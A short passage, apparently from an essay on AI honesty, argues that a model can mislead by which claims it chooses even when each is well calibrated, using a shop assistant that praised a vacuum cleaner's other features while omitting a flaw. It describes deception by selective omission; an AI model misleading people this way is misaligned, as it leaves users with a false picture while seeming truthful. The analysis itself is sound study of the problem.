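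A model can also mislead through its choice of claims, even when its confidence in each one is accurate. The shop assistant that praised a vacuum cleaner's other features could have given a well-calibrated probability for each claim, and a reward for calibration would not have encouraged it to mention what it left out.
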